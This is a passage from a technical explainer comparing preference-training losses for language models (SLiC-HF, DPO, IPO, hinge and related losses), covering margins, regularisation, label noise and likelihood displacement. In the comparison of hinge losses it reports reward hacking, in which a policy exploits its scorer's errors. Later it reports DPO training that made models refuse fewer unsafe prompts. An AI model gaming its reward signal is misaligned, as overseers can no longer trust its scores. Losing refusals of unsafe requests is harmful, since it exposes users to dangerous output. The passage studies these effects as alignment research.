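The raw hinge may have made this worse. Longer texts usually have lower log-probabilities. Suppose the preferred summary has ten more tokens than the rejected one, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by one. The gap starts at −10, and the hinge loss keeps raising it until it reaches +1. If raters had preferred the shorter summary, the gap would have started at +10 and the loss would have been zero. So the loss trains hardest on pairs in which the longer response won, whatever length raters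 prefer overall. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't be the full explanation, since PPO lengthened summaries too.

### The hinge on the margin

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, introduced the second loss four months later. They treated βh as a classifier's score, which DPO fits by logistic regression. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that tries to leave a clear gap between two classes, would use a hinge loss instead:

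max(0, 1 − βh).

This loss reaches zero at h = 1/β, so 1/β does the job that δ does in SLiC-HF. Written out, the condition for zero loss is

log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) ≥ 1/β + log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l).

The new loss is the old hinge with a different threshold for each pair. The threshold is higher if the reference policy already favours the preferred response and lower if it favours the rejected one. If δ = 1/β, the two losses have the same threshold whenever the reference policy gives both responses equal probability.

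The two losses can disagree on the pair used earlier to illustrate DPO. The policy's log-probabilities are −42 for the preferred response and −41 for the rejected one, and the margin h is 5. Take δ = 1 and β = 1, so that each hinge reaches zero at a gap of one unit. The raw gap is −1, so the SLiC-HF hinge is 2 and training on this pair continues. The normalised hinge is zero because the margin is above 1, so training on this pair stops.

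The two losses disagree in the opposite way if the rater had chosen the other response and training has only just begun. The preferred response then starts with the reference policy's lead of 6, so the SLiC-HF hinge is zero and the pair contributes no gradient to it. The normalised hinge is 1, because h is zero for every pair at the start. The difference arises because the SLiC-HF hinge depends on whether the policy ranks the pair correctly, while the normalised hinge depends on whether the policy has moved far enough from the reference in the right direction.

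Typical values of β give the normalised loss a higher threshold than in this example. At β = 0.1 the threshold is h = 10, and the pair above would still have a loss of 0.5. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.05, which raises the threshold to 20.

The normalised hinge also has a clearer objective behind it. By the result of Tang and colleagues, minimising it gives the policy that RLHF would reach with a reward model trained on the same hinge loss. That reward model records which response most raters prefer, but not by how much. If 73% of raters prefer y_w, the expected loss on the pair is

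0.73·max(0, 1 − βh) + 0.27·max(0, 1 + βh).

This loss falls with a slope of −0.46 between βh = −1 and βh = 1 and rises with a slope of 0.27 beyond 1, so its minimum is at βh = 1. The minimum is at the same point whether the majority is 51% or 99%. The original SLiC-HF loss has no such derivation from the RLHF objective, and Liu and colleagues described it as lacking theoretical understanding.

### Does the normalisation help?

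Liu and colleagues trained the same 770-million-parameter T5 model with each hinge. On the human TL;DR pairs, the ranking model scored the raw hinge higher, at 86.9% against 83.9% for the normalised one. When PaLM 2-L, a separate Google language model, judged the summaries, the normalised hinge scored higher, at 66.6% against 60.5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a policy exploits its scorer's errors. The normalised hinge also scored higher on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, at 22.9% against 15.7% with PaLM 2-L as judge.

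When samples from the fine-tuned model replaced the human pairs, the difference between the two hinge losses on TL;DR shrank to about one point (67.3% against 68.5%). On the dialogues, the new data raised the two losses' results to 30.7% and 36.0%, a far larger gain than normalisation gave. Liu and colleagues' own method, rejection sampling, keeps each sample with a probability that rises with its reward, to imitate draws from the optimal policy. With this method, the normalised hinge loss reached 70.8% on TL;DR and 38.6% on the dialogues.

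This test differed somewhat from SLiC-HF as published. Liu and colleagues left out the cross-entropy term, so nothing in the raw hinge loss kept the model near the fine-tuned one, and their setting of 0.05 corresponds to δ = 20, whereas SLiC-HF used δ = 1. They justified the omission with a separate test in which cross-entropy weights (λ) from 0 to 500 all gave PaLM 2-L win rates between 67.3% and 67.8%. But that test used sampled and ranked pairs, on which the raw hinge already did well. The small effect of λ = 500 is also surprising, since the cross-entropy term should overwhelm the hinge at that weight.

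### How the second loss took the name

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* credits Liu and colleagues with the normalisation but then calls their formula "the SLiC loss". Tang and colleagues also label max(0, 1 − βh) as SLiC, noting that they omit the original's supervised term. *BPO* (2024) attributes the normalised formula to the SLiC-HF paper alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints it under the name SLiC-HF with both a threshold δ and a coefficient β, although only their ratio determines where the loss reaches zero.

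Other papers keep the original loss. *SimPO* (2024), which proposes a preference loss without a reference policy, uses the raw hinge plus cross-entropy on the preferred response as its SLiC-HF baseline. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) writes the loss the same way. SLiC results in different papers may therefore come from different losses.

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, also groups the two losses under one option, "hinge". The option applies the normalised loss, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page describes its beta as the reciprocal of the margin. Yet the *TRL documentation* recommends it for reproducing both SLiC-HF and Liu and colleagues' method. Users can add a cross-entropy term on the preferred response through a separate option, but the hinge term still includes the reference policy. The cross-entropy option also works with DPO, and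 the documentation combines the two to reproduce Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, a 2024 method for training models on reasoning problems.

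## What does each loss do to the same pair of responses?

The losses for DPO, IPO and the normalised form of SLiC all depend on a preference pair only through the margin h. Tang and colleagues use this in their Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) framework, which writes each loss as f(βh). With z = βh, f(z) is log(1 + e^(−z)) for DPO, (z − 1)² for IPO and max(0, 1 − z), the hinge loss, for normalised SLiC.

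Each of these functions stands in for the classification error, which is 1 for a pair with a negative margin and 0 for a pair with a positive one. Training can't minimise this error directly because it is flat except for a jump at zero, so it has no useful gradient. A convex function that slopes downwards at zero does have one, and Tang and colleagues require f to have both properties. The squared and hinge losses are never lower than the classification error, and neither is the logistic loss once it is divided by log 2, so a low average loss limits the share of pairs in the wrong order. For example, if the average DPO loss is 0.1, at most about 14% of pairs are in the wrong order.

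GPO's f is easy to confuse with the Ψ in the ΨPO objective of Azar and colleagues. Ψ applies to the raters' preference probability, in an objective that training maximises, while f applies to the policy's margin, in a loss that training minimises. For IPO, Ψ is the identity and f is a squared error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) merges the two by defining ΨPO as the average of a convex function Ψ(βh), a definition it attributes to Azar and colleagues. The losses it lists are the GPO ones, but its definition no longer shows the link between IPO and win rates.

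### Where the push stops

Training widens a pair's margin where the loss has a negative slope in h and narrows it where the slope is positive.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Slope in h | Push stops at | Beyond that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−βh)) | −β·σ(−βh) | never | the push weakens but never reaches zero |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 2h − 1/τ | h = 1/(2τ) | the loss pulls the margin back, harder the further it has gone |
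| Hinge | max(0, 1 − βh) | −β, then 0 | h = 1/β | the pair has no effect |

The pair used earlier to illustrate DPO has a margin of 5. With β = τ = 0.1, DPO still widens this margin, at about three quarters of its initial strength. The hinge loss widens it at full strength until h = 10. IPO leaves it unchanged because 5 is its target. If training on other pairs raises the margin to 12, DPO still widens it, the hinge loss has no gradient, and IPO reduces it towards 5.

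The sizes of the slopes cannot be compared between rows, because any of the losses can be multiplied by a constant, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel its effect.

Tang and colleagues add three functions from the classification literature that had no counterpart in preference training. The exponential loss, e^(−βh), and the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^(βh))², both keep decreasing however large h gets. The Savage loss also flattens out for badly misordered pairs, and it isn't convex because it stays between 0 and 1. The truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − βh)², reaches zero at h = 1/β and stays there, like the hinge. When Tang and colleagues repeated Azar and colleagues' three-response experiment with all six functions, the logistic, exponential and Savage losses put all the probability on the winning response, and the other three did not.

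### Four ways to write the IPO coefficient

Papers define the coefficient in the IPO loss differently. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βh − 1)², which has its minimum at h = 1/β. The original loss has its minimum at h = 1/(2τ), so their β is twice the original τ. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses (βh − ½)², so its β equals the original τ. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) lists IPO as (h − τ)². Here τ is the target itself, so raising it loosens the regularisation instead of tightening it as in the original.

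| Source | IPO loss | Target margin | Target at a coefficient of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 1/(2τ) | 5 |
| Tang and colleagues | (βh − 1)² | 1/β | 10 |
| *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* | (βh − ½)² | 1/(2β) | 5 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | (h − τ)² | τ | 0.1 |

A developer who copies "0.1" from one paper into code that follows another can therefore double the target or make it 50 times smaller. Even with consistent notation, the same number in different losses doesn't mean the same amount of regularisation, as pairs with divided votes show.

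### The best margin when raters disagree

Suppose that a share p of raters prefers y₁ to y₂, and let h be the margin of y₁ over y₂. A vote for y₂ enters the loss with the margin reversed, so the average loss on the pair is

p·f(βh) + (1 − p)·f(−βh).

For DPO, this average is lowest when σ(βh) = p, which gives h = log[p/(1 − p)]/β. For IPO, the target margin is 1/(2τ) for each y₁ vote and −1/(2τ) for each y₂ vote, so the average squared error is smallest at their weighted mean, h = (2p − 1)/(2τ). For the hinge loss, the best margin is 1/β if most but not all votes favour y₁. If all votes favour y₁, every margin from 1/β upwards is equally good. If the vote is tied, every margin between −1/β and 1/β is equally good.

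The table gives these margins for β = τ = 0.1, with a further column for IPO at τ = 0.025.

| Share preferring y₁ | DPO | IPO | Hinge | IPO, τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 | 10 | 19.6 |
| 100% | no finite optimum | 5 | 10 or more | 20 |

Margins are logarithms, so the differences are larger than they look. If 80% of raters prefer y₁, DPO makes y₁ about a million times as likely relative to y₂ as it was under the reference policy. The hinge loss makes it about 22,000 times as likely, and IPO 20 times. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* gives the general formula for DPO: perfect training multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is the odds among raters raised to the tenth power.

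The three losses preserve different information about the votes. DPO's margin is proportional to the log-odds, so it is much larger for a 99% preference than for an 80% one. IPO's margin is proportional to the lead in votes, which can't exceed 100 percentage points. The hinge margin depends only on which response the majority chose.

This makes the hinge loss sensitive to sampling error when opinion is almost evenly split. If five raters judge a pair that the whole population would split 55 to 45, the majority of the five will pick the less popular response about 41% of the time. The best hinge margin then moves from 10 to −10. If the five votes split three to two, the best margin is 4.1 for DPO and 1 for IPO in favor of whichever response wins, so the same sampling error changes the margin less.

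The last column of the table shows how to match IPO to DPO. Near zero, DPO's logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), is approximately a parabola with its lowest point at z = 2. Tang and colleagues use this kind of approximation to show that any smooth GPO loss behaves like IPO while the policy is close to the reference. The IPO loss that matches DPO has a target of 2/β, so τ = β/4. At matched coefficients, the two losses differ mainly on pairs where nearly all the votes agree. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.025, they agree on a 55% preference and differ only slightly on an 80% preference, but on a 99% preference DPO's margin is more than twice IPO's. A comparison of DPO and IPO at equal coefficients therefore mostly measures the difference in regularisation strength.

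On divided pairs, the votes for the less popular response alone keep IPO's margins moderate. The truncated quadratic lacks IPO's pull back to the target, and its best margin at any p below 1 is also proportional to 2p − 1. The pull matters when the recorded votes agree, as they always do in a dataset with one vote per pair.

In such a dataset, no pair has a vote share like 80%. The network can only estimate one by giving similar margins to similar pairs whose votes differ. The formulas also treat each pair in isolation, but in a larger dataset IPO's best margin depends on the two responses' win rates against μ, not on p alone.

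### What a low loss guarantees

A loss is calibrated for classification if minimising it gives the margin the right sign for every pair on which raters are not evenly split. The best margins in the table are all positive, so all three losses meet this condition on a single pair. Tang and colleagues cite a theorem from classification theory that extends the result to many pairs if the model can assign each pair its own value. Calibration is therefore no reason to prefer one of these losses to another.

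Wills and colleagues work out what calibration means for DPO when training stops short of the minimum. They define contextual preference accuracy as the chance that the policy has moved in the direction of a rater's choice, which means raising the chosen response's probability relative to the other's, compared with the reference policy. Ties count half. No policy can reach 100% if raters disagree: when every pair splits 80 to 20, the highest possible accuracy is 80%. They then show that

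shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss),

where the excess loss is the average DPO loss minus the lowest value that any predictor could reach. An excess of 0.01 guarantees an accuracy within 14 percentage points of the best possible, and an excess of 0.001 within 4.5 points. Wills and colleagues present the inequality as a standard property of the logistic loss, and their own contribution is its application to policies. DPO computes each margin from two separate scores, so if preferences are inconsistent, it may be unable to bring the excess loss down to zero.

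Some losses have a stronger property, which lets a developer recover the share of votes, p, from the trained margin, h. For an isolated pair, p = σ(βh) under DPO and p = ½ + τh under IPO. Under IPO with τ = 0.1, for example, a margin of 3 corresponds to 80%. The share can't be recovered under the hinge loss, because all majorities lead to the same margin. Agarwal and colleagues use the statistical term "proper" for losses whose minimiser is a fixed function of p, and they base their analysis of offline training on this property.

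Their analysis also gives IPO an advantage in precision. They bound the distance between the trained policy and the best one, and the bound is tighter for losses that curve more strongly around the minimum. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens as margins grow. The logistic loss is about 25 times flatter around its best margin for a 99% preference than for an even split. A DPO run can therefore have a nearly optimal loss while its margins on lopsided pairs are still far from optimal.

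### What accuracy on pairs says about generated text

Developers often monitor preference training by reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy with perfect reward accuracy over all possible responses, meaning that its implicit reward puts every two responses in their true order, has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. This holds whatever the size of the margins, because the policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its true reward, which moves probability from worse responses to better ones.

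The guarantee covers every response the reference policy could produce, not just the pairs in a dataset on which accuracy is measured. Accuracy on those pairs can be high even when both responses lose probability to text that no rater has seen. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses this fall in the preferred response's probability, known as likelihood displacement, for a class of losses that includes DPO, IPO and SLiC. The analysis assumes that, at the start of training, the loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. This is true of all three losses unless the loss on the pair is already zero, so changing the function applied to the margin doesn't remove the problem.

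A policy can have a positive margin and still give the rejected response more probability, because the margin measures only the change from the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. On one validation set, two 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, Zephyr and Tulu 2, each had a ranking accuracy of 42%. Perfect DPO training on the true vote shares would have given about 99% for typical values of β. Part of the low score comes from length, because preferred responses tend to be longer and longer texts have lower probabilities. Dividing log-probabilities by length raised the two scores to 54% and 53%, still far below the 97% to 98% that perfect training would have given with the same adjustment.

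Ranking accuracy is an unreliable guide to the quality of generated text. The same study found that ranking accuracy and the win rate of the model's responses rose together early in training, while the policy was near the reference, but moved in opposite directions once the policy was too far from it. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its ranking accuracy could therefore choose one that produces worse responses.

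### Which loss do wrong labels hurt most?

Suppose a share ε of the labels is flipped at random, in addition to any real disagreement among raters. A true preference of p then appears in the data as ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If ε is below one half, the majority stays the same, and so does the best hinge margin. IPO's best margins are all multiplied by 1 − 2ε, as if τ were somewhat larger. DPO's best margins shrink by a larger proportion when the preference is stronger. With 10% of labels flipped and β = 0.1, the best margin falls from 13.9 to 10.5 for an 80% preference, and from 46 to 21 for a 99% preference. So when every pair has many votes, these random errors shrink the DPO and IPO margins but don't reverse any preference.

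When each pair has only one vote, no correct vote on that pair can offset a wrong one. If the network is flexible enough to memorise the wrong label, the error harms DPO most, because DPO pushes the margin in the wrong direction without limit, while the hinge loss stops at 1/β and IPO at 1/(2τ).

The order changes if the network has learned the right preference from similar pairs and so can't memorise the wrong label. A mislabelled pair then has a large negative margin, say −20. Compared with the start of training, its pull is unchanged under the hinge loss, 1.8 times as strong under DPO at β = 0.1, and 5 times as strong under IPO at τ = 0.1. IPO's squared error gives extreme cases more influence than the other two losses do, but IPO also limits the margins of correctly labelled pairs, which makes such large negative margins less common. Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes over the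 data, which limits memorisation, so IPO isn't obviously the safer choice for noisy labels.

Two repairs for DPO use the loss on the pair with its labels swapped, and they pull in opposite directions. Conservative DPO, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes as the most representative method for uncertain labels, adds a share of the swapped loss. If that share is 10%, training behaves as if one vote in ten had gone the other way, and the best margin for a unanimous pair becomes finite, at 22 for β = 0.1. The robust loss from *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) subtracts the swapped loss instead:

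[(1 − ε)·L(y_w, y_l) − ε·L(y_l, y_w)]/(1 − 2ε),

where L is the DPO loss with the first response treated as preferred. On average over random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real noise rates between 5% and 20%.

The robust loss removes the bias from flipped labels, but it worsens DPO's lack of a stopping point. The loss with the labels swapped equals the ordinary DPO loss plus βh, so the robust loss simplifies to the DPO loss minus εβh/(1 − 2ε). On a pair with a single vote, this falls without limit as the margin grows, and the gradient never drops below a fixed size. A developer with many votes per pair can use the correction to recover the true log-odds. With one vote per pair, conservative DPO is safer.

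Nishimori and colleagues don't need to know the noise rate because they choose a loss for which f(z) + f(−z) is constant. Flipping a share ε of the labels then multiplies the average loss by 1 − 2ε and adds a constant, so the minimum stays where it was. DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss don't have this property at any margin. The hinge loss has it only for margins between −1/β and 1/β, which is where its best margins on divided pairs lie. The sigmoid loss, σ(−z), is one of the losses that have it at every margin. It levels off for badly misordered pairs, which limits the influence of any one label, but such bounded losses are not convex.

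Nishimori and colleagues also allow the error rate to depend on which of the two responses is truly better. This covers raters who tend to favour one model, if that model's responses always come first in the pair. They show that such one-sided errors have the same effect on the loss as random flips at an averaged rate, because swapping the two responses also swaps the label. Their noise model assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on what the responses contain. Raters who favour longer answers break this assumption, and if they favour them consistently enough to change which response the majority prefers, all these losses will train the policy to write longer answers.

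## How does each method keep the model near the reference policy?

A policy that drifts far from its reference can lose fluency and knowledge that the preference pairs don't cover. RLHF limits this drift with a KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy during training. Nash learning does too, and its Nash-MD algorithm also mixes the reference policy into the opponent. DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge loss don't sample responses during training, so they can only restrain the margin on recorded pairs. SLiC-HF adds a cross-entropy loss on a target text. With any of these methods, stopping training early also keeps the policy near the reference, because training starts there.

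### The penalty inside a contrastive loss

The DPO loss comes from an objective with a KL penalty, but the formula has no separate penalty term. Tang and colleagues bring one out by expanding a loss f(βh) around h = 0, where the policy equals the reference:

E[f(βh)] ≈ f(0) + f'(0)·β·E[h] + ½·f''(0)·β²·E[h²].

The slope f'(0) is negative, so the second term rewards wider margins in favour of preferred responses. If f''(0) is positive, the last term penalises margins in either direction. Both averages run over pairs from the data distribution μ. Swapping a pair's labels changes the sign of h but not h², so the raters' votes affect only the second term. If raters split evenly on a pair, the second term cancels out for that pair and only the penalty remains.

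The ratio |f''(0)/f'(0)| measures the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy relative to the push toward preferred responses. For DPO's logistic loss, f'(0) = −½ and f''(0) = ¼, so the ratio is ½. For the squared loss (βh − 1)², f'(0) = −2 and f''(0) = 2, so the ratio is 1. At the same β, the squared loss restrains the policy twice as strongly near the reference.

The hinge loss equals 1 − βh for every margin h below 1/β, so its second derivative at h = 0 is zero, and its Taylor expansion around that point has no quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The loss limits that movement only through the kink at h = 1/β, which doesn't affect the derivatives at h = 0. Beyond the kink, the loss is zero, so a larger margin no longer reduces it.

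The quadratic approximation to DPO's loss is accurate only while βh is small. At β = 0.1 and h = 5, the true loss and the approximation are both 0.47. At h = 40, the true loss is 0.02, but the approximation is back at 0.69, its value at h = 0. The squared penalty describes DPO early in training but later greatly overstates how strongly DPO keeps the model near the reference policy.

Tang and colleagues measured the KL divergence of summarisation models trained with six losses. At small β the losses barely differed. At large β, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closest to the reference, the hinge came next, and the logistic, exponential and Savage losses allowed the most movement. The ratio at zero doesn't explain this order, because it is 1 for both the exponential and squared losses. The three losses that allowed the most movement all have slopes that never reach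 zero, so behaviour at large margins seems to matter more.

### The same penalty on different samples

The KL penalty can also be written as a squared penalty. Let u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that the KL divergence is the average of u over the policy's own responses. Its gradient is

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[u(y)·∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average of the log-ratio u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from the policy. Its gradient is the average of u(y)·∇log π(y), since differentiating u adds only the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero because the probabilities sum to one. Differentiating ½u(y)² on responses drawn from the policy and then held fixed gives the same average gradient. A gradient step that reduces the KL divergence is therefore, on average, a step that shrinks the squared log-ratio on the policy's own samples.

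For pairs, the corresponding penalty is ½h², with h = u(y) − u(y'). Its gradient is

[u(y) − u(y')]·[∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y')].

If y and y' are independent draws from the policy, the cross terms average to zero and each of the other two terms equals the KL gradient. The pair penalty ½h² therefore has twice the gradient of the KL divergence, and ¼h² would match it exactly. Tang and colleagues equate the KL gradient with that of ½h² because their derivation contains an extra factor of one half. This error affects only the effective regularisation strength, so their conclusion still holds that offline losses apply the same kind of penalty as RLHF, but to responses from μ instead of the policy.

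Tang and colleagues built a one-dimensional example in which this matters. The reference is a mixture of three Gaussians centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and the policy is the same mixture shifted by an adjustable amount c. The data distribution μ has three narrower peaks in random positions. Both penalties are zero at c = 0, but the squared penalty on samples from μ has other local minima, some at values of c far from zero. Gradient descent on it could settle at one of these and never return to the reference. However, training begins at c = 0, and near that point the two penalties rise and fall together.

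A summarisation model trained with the squared loss showed the same pattern. With a large β, the KL divergence and the squared penalty rose together. With a small β, the squared penalty grew quickly and gave little indication of the KL divergence.

Where the KL divergence and the squared penalty were correlated, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Both grew about a hundredfold, although Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as varying far more. For small changes to the policy, ½h² averaged over the policy's own samples would be about twice the KL divergence, but the measured penalty was about a tenth of the KL divergence. This suggests that the policy had changed much more on its own text than on the text in the dataset.

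The number of training steps also controls how far the policy moves from the reference. In these experiments, a developer could, within limits, reach a chosen KL divergence at a given β by picking the right checkpoint. At β = 0.01 the policy easily moved too far, and at β = 100 it stayed too close to perform best.

### What the margin leaves free

A margin constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so the probabilities themselves can still move far from the reference policy. In an example from Azar and colleagues, raters compare only two of three responses, y₁ and y₂. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the raters always choose y₁, and τ = 1, then the IPO loss is zero whenever y₁ is 1.65 times as likely as y₂. Probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0% satisfy this, and so do 0.62%, 0.38% and 99%. If each response had its own adjustable score,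 gradient descent from the reference would leave y₃ at about 32.6%. It would stay that close because training started at the reference, not because of the loss, and in a real network the shared parameters can move y₃'s probability much further.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO and IPO need data with global coverage to guarantee a good policy. Global coverage means that no policy under consideration makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the reference does. RLHF needs this condition to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

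The counterexample for DPO again has three responses, but the reference policy produces only two of them. If the implicit rewards of those two are each lowered by 0.1 from their values under the optimal policy, the margin between them stays the same, and so does the DPO loss. But each probability shrinks by a factor of e^(0.1/β). At β = 0.1, this leaves 37% for the two responses together, and the other 63% goes to the response that the reference policy never produces. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, although the implicit rewards are off by only 0.1 on everything in the data.

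RLHF avoids this outcome if its reward model has bounded outputs. With rewards between −R and R, the KL divergence of its optimal policy is at most 2R/β, or 20 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. In practice, the divergence in the DPO example would be finite rather than infinite, though possibly very large, because a language model normally gives every string some probability. Even with RLHF's bound, a policy with a modest KL divergence can make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference does, and the reward model may be wrong about exactly those responses.

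### Where the lost probability goes

When both responses in a pair become less likely, other text must become more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* studied this using one prompt at a time and single-token responses. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The researchers briefly fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained them with DPO. They averaged the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability over ten prompts.

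Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the responses whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39% and made "No" and "Never" more likely. The shift was sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". IPO reportedly produced similar results.

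A model scores each token by multiplying an internal vector for the context by a fixed vector for that token. Training on a pair moves the context vector along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for brevity, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−2, 0) and "Yes" at (1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), and adding it to the context vector changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. The margin between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but probability also shifts from "No" to "Yes", because the subtraction cancels what the two answers have in common and leaves a step towards agreement.

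For longer responses, the researchers derived a similarity measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖²,

and their theory predicts that the preferred response loses more probability when it is higher. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the range of scores. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the order of the scores matched the order of the losses exactly, and in the lowest-scoring sets the preferred responses gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the losses.

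The most worrying result came from safety training, where DPO made models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. The training pairs were answers to unsafe prompts, sampled from models that already refused most of them. Refusals were labelled as preferred, and when both answers were refusals, as they were for more than 70% of the prompts, a separate reward model chose between them. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell similarly.

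Song and colleagues argue that a falling probability for the preferred response is desirable when the best response is missing from the data. In a version of their example, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the policy's scores are linear in these features, and all three responses start at 33%. Raters compare only the second and third, and prefer the second. Once the margin between those two reaches 2, the second has fallen to 12% and the third to 2%, while the first has risen to 87%. If quality increases from the third response to the first, training has shifted probability to a better response that no rater saw. The same mechanism made "Yes" more likely in the earlier example, so whether displacement helps depends on which responses lie further along the direction of training.

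This may be why DPO often improves general assistants even as the preferred responses lose probability. The refusal experiment was hard for DPO because most pairs contained two refusals, which gave little information about the difference between refusing and complying.

Later work supports the role of similarity and describes when displacement occurs. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that under DPO, the preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected response's fell throughout. Early stopping could therefore prevent some of the preferred response's decline. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step on one pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the preferred response, and suggested that this spillover may cause displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference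 Alignment* (September 2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

### Penalties that reach beyond the pairs

The most direct fix is to restore the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, as Song and colleagues do in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which adds the penalty to the DPO loss. The model must generate text during training, but the text needs no labels and the method needs no reward model.

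They compared HyPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models and GPT-4 as judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also kept the larger model closer to the reference policy over five passes through the data. HyPO's win rates were still below those reported for PPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning.

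Jiang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with cross-entropy on the data used to train the reference policy, which takes less compute because it needs no new samples. In the refusal experiment, adding cross-entropy to DPO prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again beyond that. For this task, choosing pairs with clearly different responses worked better than changing the loss, but it discarded most of the data.

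*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that even a correctly computed KL penalty is too weak, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. If a policy moves 10% of its probability to a response that the reference produces once in a million samples, the KL divergence is only about 1.1. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy, is about 10,000. It is also one less than the average of π/π_ref under the policy, so it measures how poorly the reference covers what the policy produces.

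Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), combines the two divergences. Write z for π(y)/π_ref(y). Adding half the χ² divergence to the KL divergence in the RLHF objective and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β(z + log z) + a constant,

where DPO has only β log z. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels within a pair and the rest of DPO's derivation goes through. The extra z makes large increases in probability much harder to justify. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.1 makes the preferred response 22,000 times as likely as before under DPO, but only about 9 times as likely under χPO.

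Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs to perform about as well as a given policy depends on how well the reference covers that policy, not on how well it covers every policy that training might reach. They also show that DPO with added cross-entropy lacks this guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which isn't true of language models. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't contradict the refusal experiment, in which cross-entropy helped.

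χPO doesn't rule out displacement. When z is small, log z dominates and the loss behaves like DPO's, so training can still widen a pair's margin by making the rejected response extremely unlikely while the preferred one also falls. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) addresses this problem more directly, by looking for other divergences that could replace KL in DPO's derivation without driving both probabilities towards zero.

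### When the reference policy ranks a pair wrongly

Staying near the reference also preserves its mistakes. Suppose the reference policy favours the rejected response by c in log-probability. To rank the pair correctly, the trained policy must raise the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one by at least c. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that this requires the DPO loss on the pair to fall to −log σ(βc) or below. At β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.44 for c = 6, not far below the starting loss of 0.69, but it is 0.007 for c = 50, a plausible gap between long responses.

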